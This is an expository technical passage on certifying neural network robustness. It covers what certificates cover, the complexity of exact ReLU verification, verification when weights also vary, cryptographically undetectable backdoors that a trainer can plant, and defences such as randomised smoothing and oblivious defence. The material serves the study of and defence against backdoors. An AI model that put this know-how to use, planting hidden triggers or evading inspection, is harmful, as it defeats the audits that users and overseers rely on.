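The theorem can be used to flag inputs close to a switch as possible locations of adversarial inputs, but closeness to a switch is weak evidence, because most switches change the slope of the scores and not the label. The label cannot change within the distance a, so a is also a guaranteed robustness radius. In the example the guaranteed radius is 0.5, while the original network's true radius is about 3.2.

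### What a certificate covers

A certificate of local robustness is a proof that a network with fixed weights gives the same label to every input within a given distance of a given input, measured in a given norm. By the triangle inequality, a certificate of radius R at x₀ also gives a radius of R − t at any input a distance t < R from x₀, but it covers no inputs outside the original ball.

Fine-tuning, pruning, rounding or any other later change to the weights voids the proof, unless the network still computes the same function. Reordering the hidden units, for example, leaves the function unchanged. The conclusion may still be true even when the proof is void, and sometimes one can show this without verifying the network again. This depends on the smallest margin anywhere in the certified region, which can be much smaller than the margin at x₀.

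Soltanalian gives a simple test in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. For each weight, the test multiplies the size of the actual change by the most that a one-unit change could move the output at any input in the region. If the sum over all the weights is below the spare margin, the verified answer still holds. The joint bound for one hidden layer works the same way.

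For ε = 0.03, the original network in the worked example has a spare margin of roughly 0.25. If the pixels average 0.5, changing every first-layer weight by up to γ lowers the margin by at most 21,200γ anywhere in the region, so the certificate holds for changes of up to about 0.000012 per weight. Storing these weights in half precision, a common 16-bit format, changes each by at most about 0.000004, which is within the limit. The bfloat16 format keeps fewer digits and can change a weight by 0.00003, which is too much for the certificate to hold, although real rounding errors would almost certainly cancel. The changes in the adversarial parameters are 0.001, more than 80 times the limit.

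A fixed spare margin protects larger networks less. Soltanalian built networks from 1 to 128 identical blocks of 32 units and added random noise to all the weights. The noise level at which the test still succeeded half the time stayed near 0.0011 when the spare margin grew with the number of blocks, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when the margin was fixed.

Exact verification of the altered weights would find the adversarial input that an accuracy test misses. However, a certificate issued before the last weight change provides little evidence about the network that people end up using.

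### How hard exact verification is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, the formal meaning of "fast". NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a quickly checkable proof. Whether x₀ has an adversarial input within ε is in NP, because the adversarial input itself is the proof. co-NP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a proof. Whether the network is robust at x₀ is in co-NP, because an adversarial input within ε proves that it is not.

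Verifying ReLU networks with fixed weights is co-NP-complete, which means that the problem is in co-NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in co-NP. Most researchers therefore expect that no verification method is both exact and fast on every network.

Units that can switch make verification difficult. Once we know which units are on, the network is linear, and linear programming can check it quickly. But if k units may switch, there are up to 2^k combinations to check. In the worked example, no unit can switch for ε below 0.005, so a single linear calculation is enough. At ε = 0.03, an input change can switch any one of the 200 units, so there are up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but no known method does this efficiently for every network.

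Searching for a backdoor is harder still. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm studied whether there is a patch, with pixel values from a finite list, that sends every allowed input to a chosen class. This problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP and co-NP. A polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks therefore cannot always answer it, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

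### When the weights can vary too

A certificate against weight and input changes together must rule out every combination of allowed weights and allowed input that produces an unsafe output. Wurm proved that deciding whether such a combination exists is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). A problem is in this class if it reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class includes all of NP, and researchers generally believe that it is larger. Deciding whether every allowed combination is safe is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ, when the network has ReLU units.

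The result holds even if every unit is linear and just passes on its weighted sum. With fixed weights, such a network is one linear map, and linear programming solves the problem quickly. With unknown weights, the equations contain products of weights and activations, much like the interaction term, and linear programming no longer applies. The problem stays complete even if the allowed ranges shrink as any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights.

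Wurm's proof fixes the input and multiplies weights from successive layers. It uses the same weight in two places, as convolutional layers do. The complexity is still open for networks in which each weight appears in only one place and varies independently, and for faults in a single weight.

Many exact verifiers express the network as linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables for the units, with the weights as constants. If the weights are also variables, the constraints contain products of variables. The theorem implies that no polynomial-size reformulation can remove these products in general unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

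Verification is easier in the setting of the one-hidden-layer constructions. (This observation is ours.) If only first-layer weights change, each independently by at most γ, and no pixel is negative, the most harmful weight change against a given rival class is the same at every input. It subtracts γ from every incoming weight of the units that favour the correct class and adds γ to every incoming weight of the units that favour the rival. Verifying this one altered network for each rival covers every allowed combination of weights and inputs, which takes nine ordinary verifications for ten classes.

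### Does random noise in the weights make verification easy?

Soltanalian proved that, under a widely believed assumption, exact ReLU verification remains hard even when a little noise is added to worst-case networks. The starting network can have any weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. If an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time for every starting network, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a small chance of error. Most researchers believe that it is not. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per unit.

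The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the network's output can reach m/3. If no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses, the output never exceeds 0.3m. Telling these two cases apart is already NP-hard. A threshold halfway between the two values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows with m, but it stays below this margin with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/8), so the noise rarely changes whether the network is safe.

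These theorems concern the hardest networks, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. Soltanalian names several cases in which fast exact methods remain possible, including networks with few inputs, few units that can switch, or large margins created by training. The theorems also do not rule out approximate methods that never issue a false certificate but may return no answer. Such a method can be fast on every network, but how often it succeeds on trained networks has to be measured experimentally.

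### Networks that look honestly trained

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an untrusted trainer can produce a network in which anyone with a secret key can flip the label of any input by changing that input slightly. Under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one.

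The theorem's assumptions depend on what the inspector can see. If the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers, the theorem applies to any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. If the inspector sees all the weights and the training data, the theorem covers only particular training methods, which build on random features. For ReLU units, it assumes that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. For cosine units, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in high dimension, are hard.

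The theorem limits certification as well as detection. Suppose an honest training procedure always produced robust networks, and a dishonest trainer could produce non-robust networks that no fast test could tell apart from the honest ones. A fast verifier that never certifies a non-robust network would have to reject the dishonest trainer's networks. It would then have to reject almost all the honest networks too, because otherwise its answers would tell the two kinds apart.

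However, nobody has shown that the honest networks are robust in the results that cover inspectors who see the weights. ReLU networks with random weights usually have nearby adversarial inputs anyway. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that both of these full-view results cover only one hidden layer. In the cosine version, an outsider can find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. The paper also proves a result for deep networks that holds against inspectors with unlimited computing power, up to a small error. But that result restricts the architecture and concerns very different inputs with unusually similar outputs, rather than small changes that flip a label.

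The adversarial parameters in the worked example have no such protection. They raise the spectral norm of the first layer from 1.14 to about 1.7, which an inspector would notice if honest training left that layer looking random.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a defender can recover an attacker's secret rule if the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn it the same way. Hiding a rule cryptographically therefore takes more control, for instance over the weights or the randomness used in training. The argument assumes that the defender can obtain representative examples of triggers, which may be difficult.

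### Defences that do not depend on detection

A user could try to remove a planted change by training the network further. This does not always work. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every network has an equivalent network of similar size that gradient descent cannot alter. The trainer could instead prove that the training followed an agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

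They also analysed randomised smoothing, which replaces the network's output at an input with an average over noisy copies of that input. This average changes slowly as the input moves, even if the trainer was malicious. The defence works only if the noise is much larger than the harmful change to the input, but more noise reduces accuracy. A trainer who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change. Moderate noise would not repair the worked example either, because the altered network is nearly linear around x₀ and averaging over symmetric noise does not move a flat boundary.

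Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing has another weakness, because a malicious trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. Their method queries the network only at random points that each look like an ordinary input, then combines the answers. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one picks a random u and asks the program for x + u, for y − u, and for the sum of the two answers. Each call is wrong 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

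In machine learning, this requires the true labels to have a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the method works when the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs such as shallow decision trees. They assume only properties of the network that they can check directly, such as its average accuracy. No comparable rule is known for working out the label of one photograph from the labels of random others.
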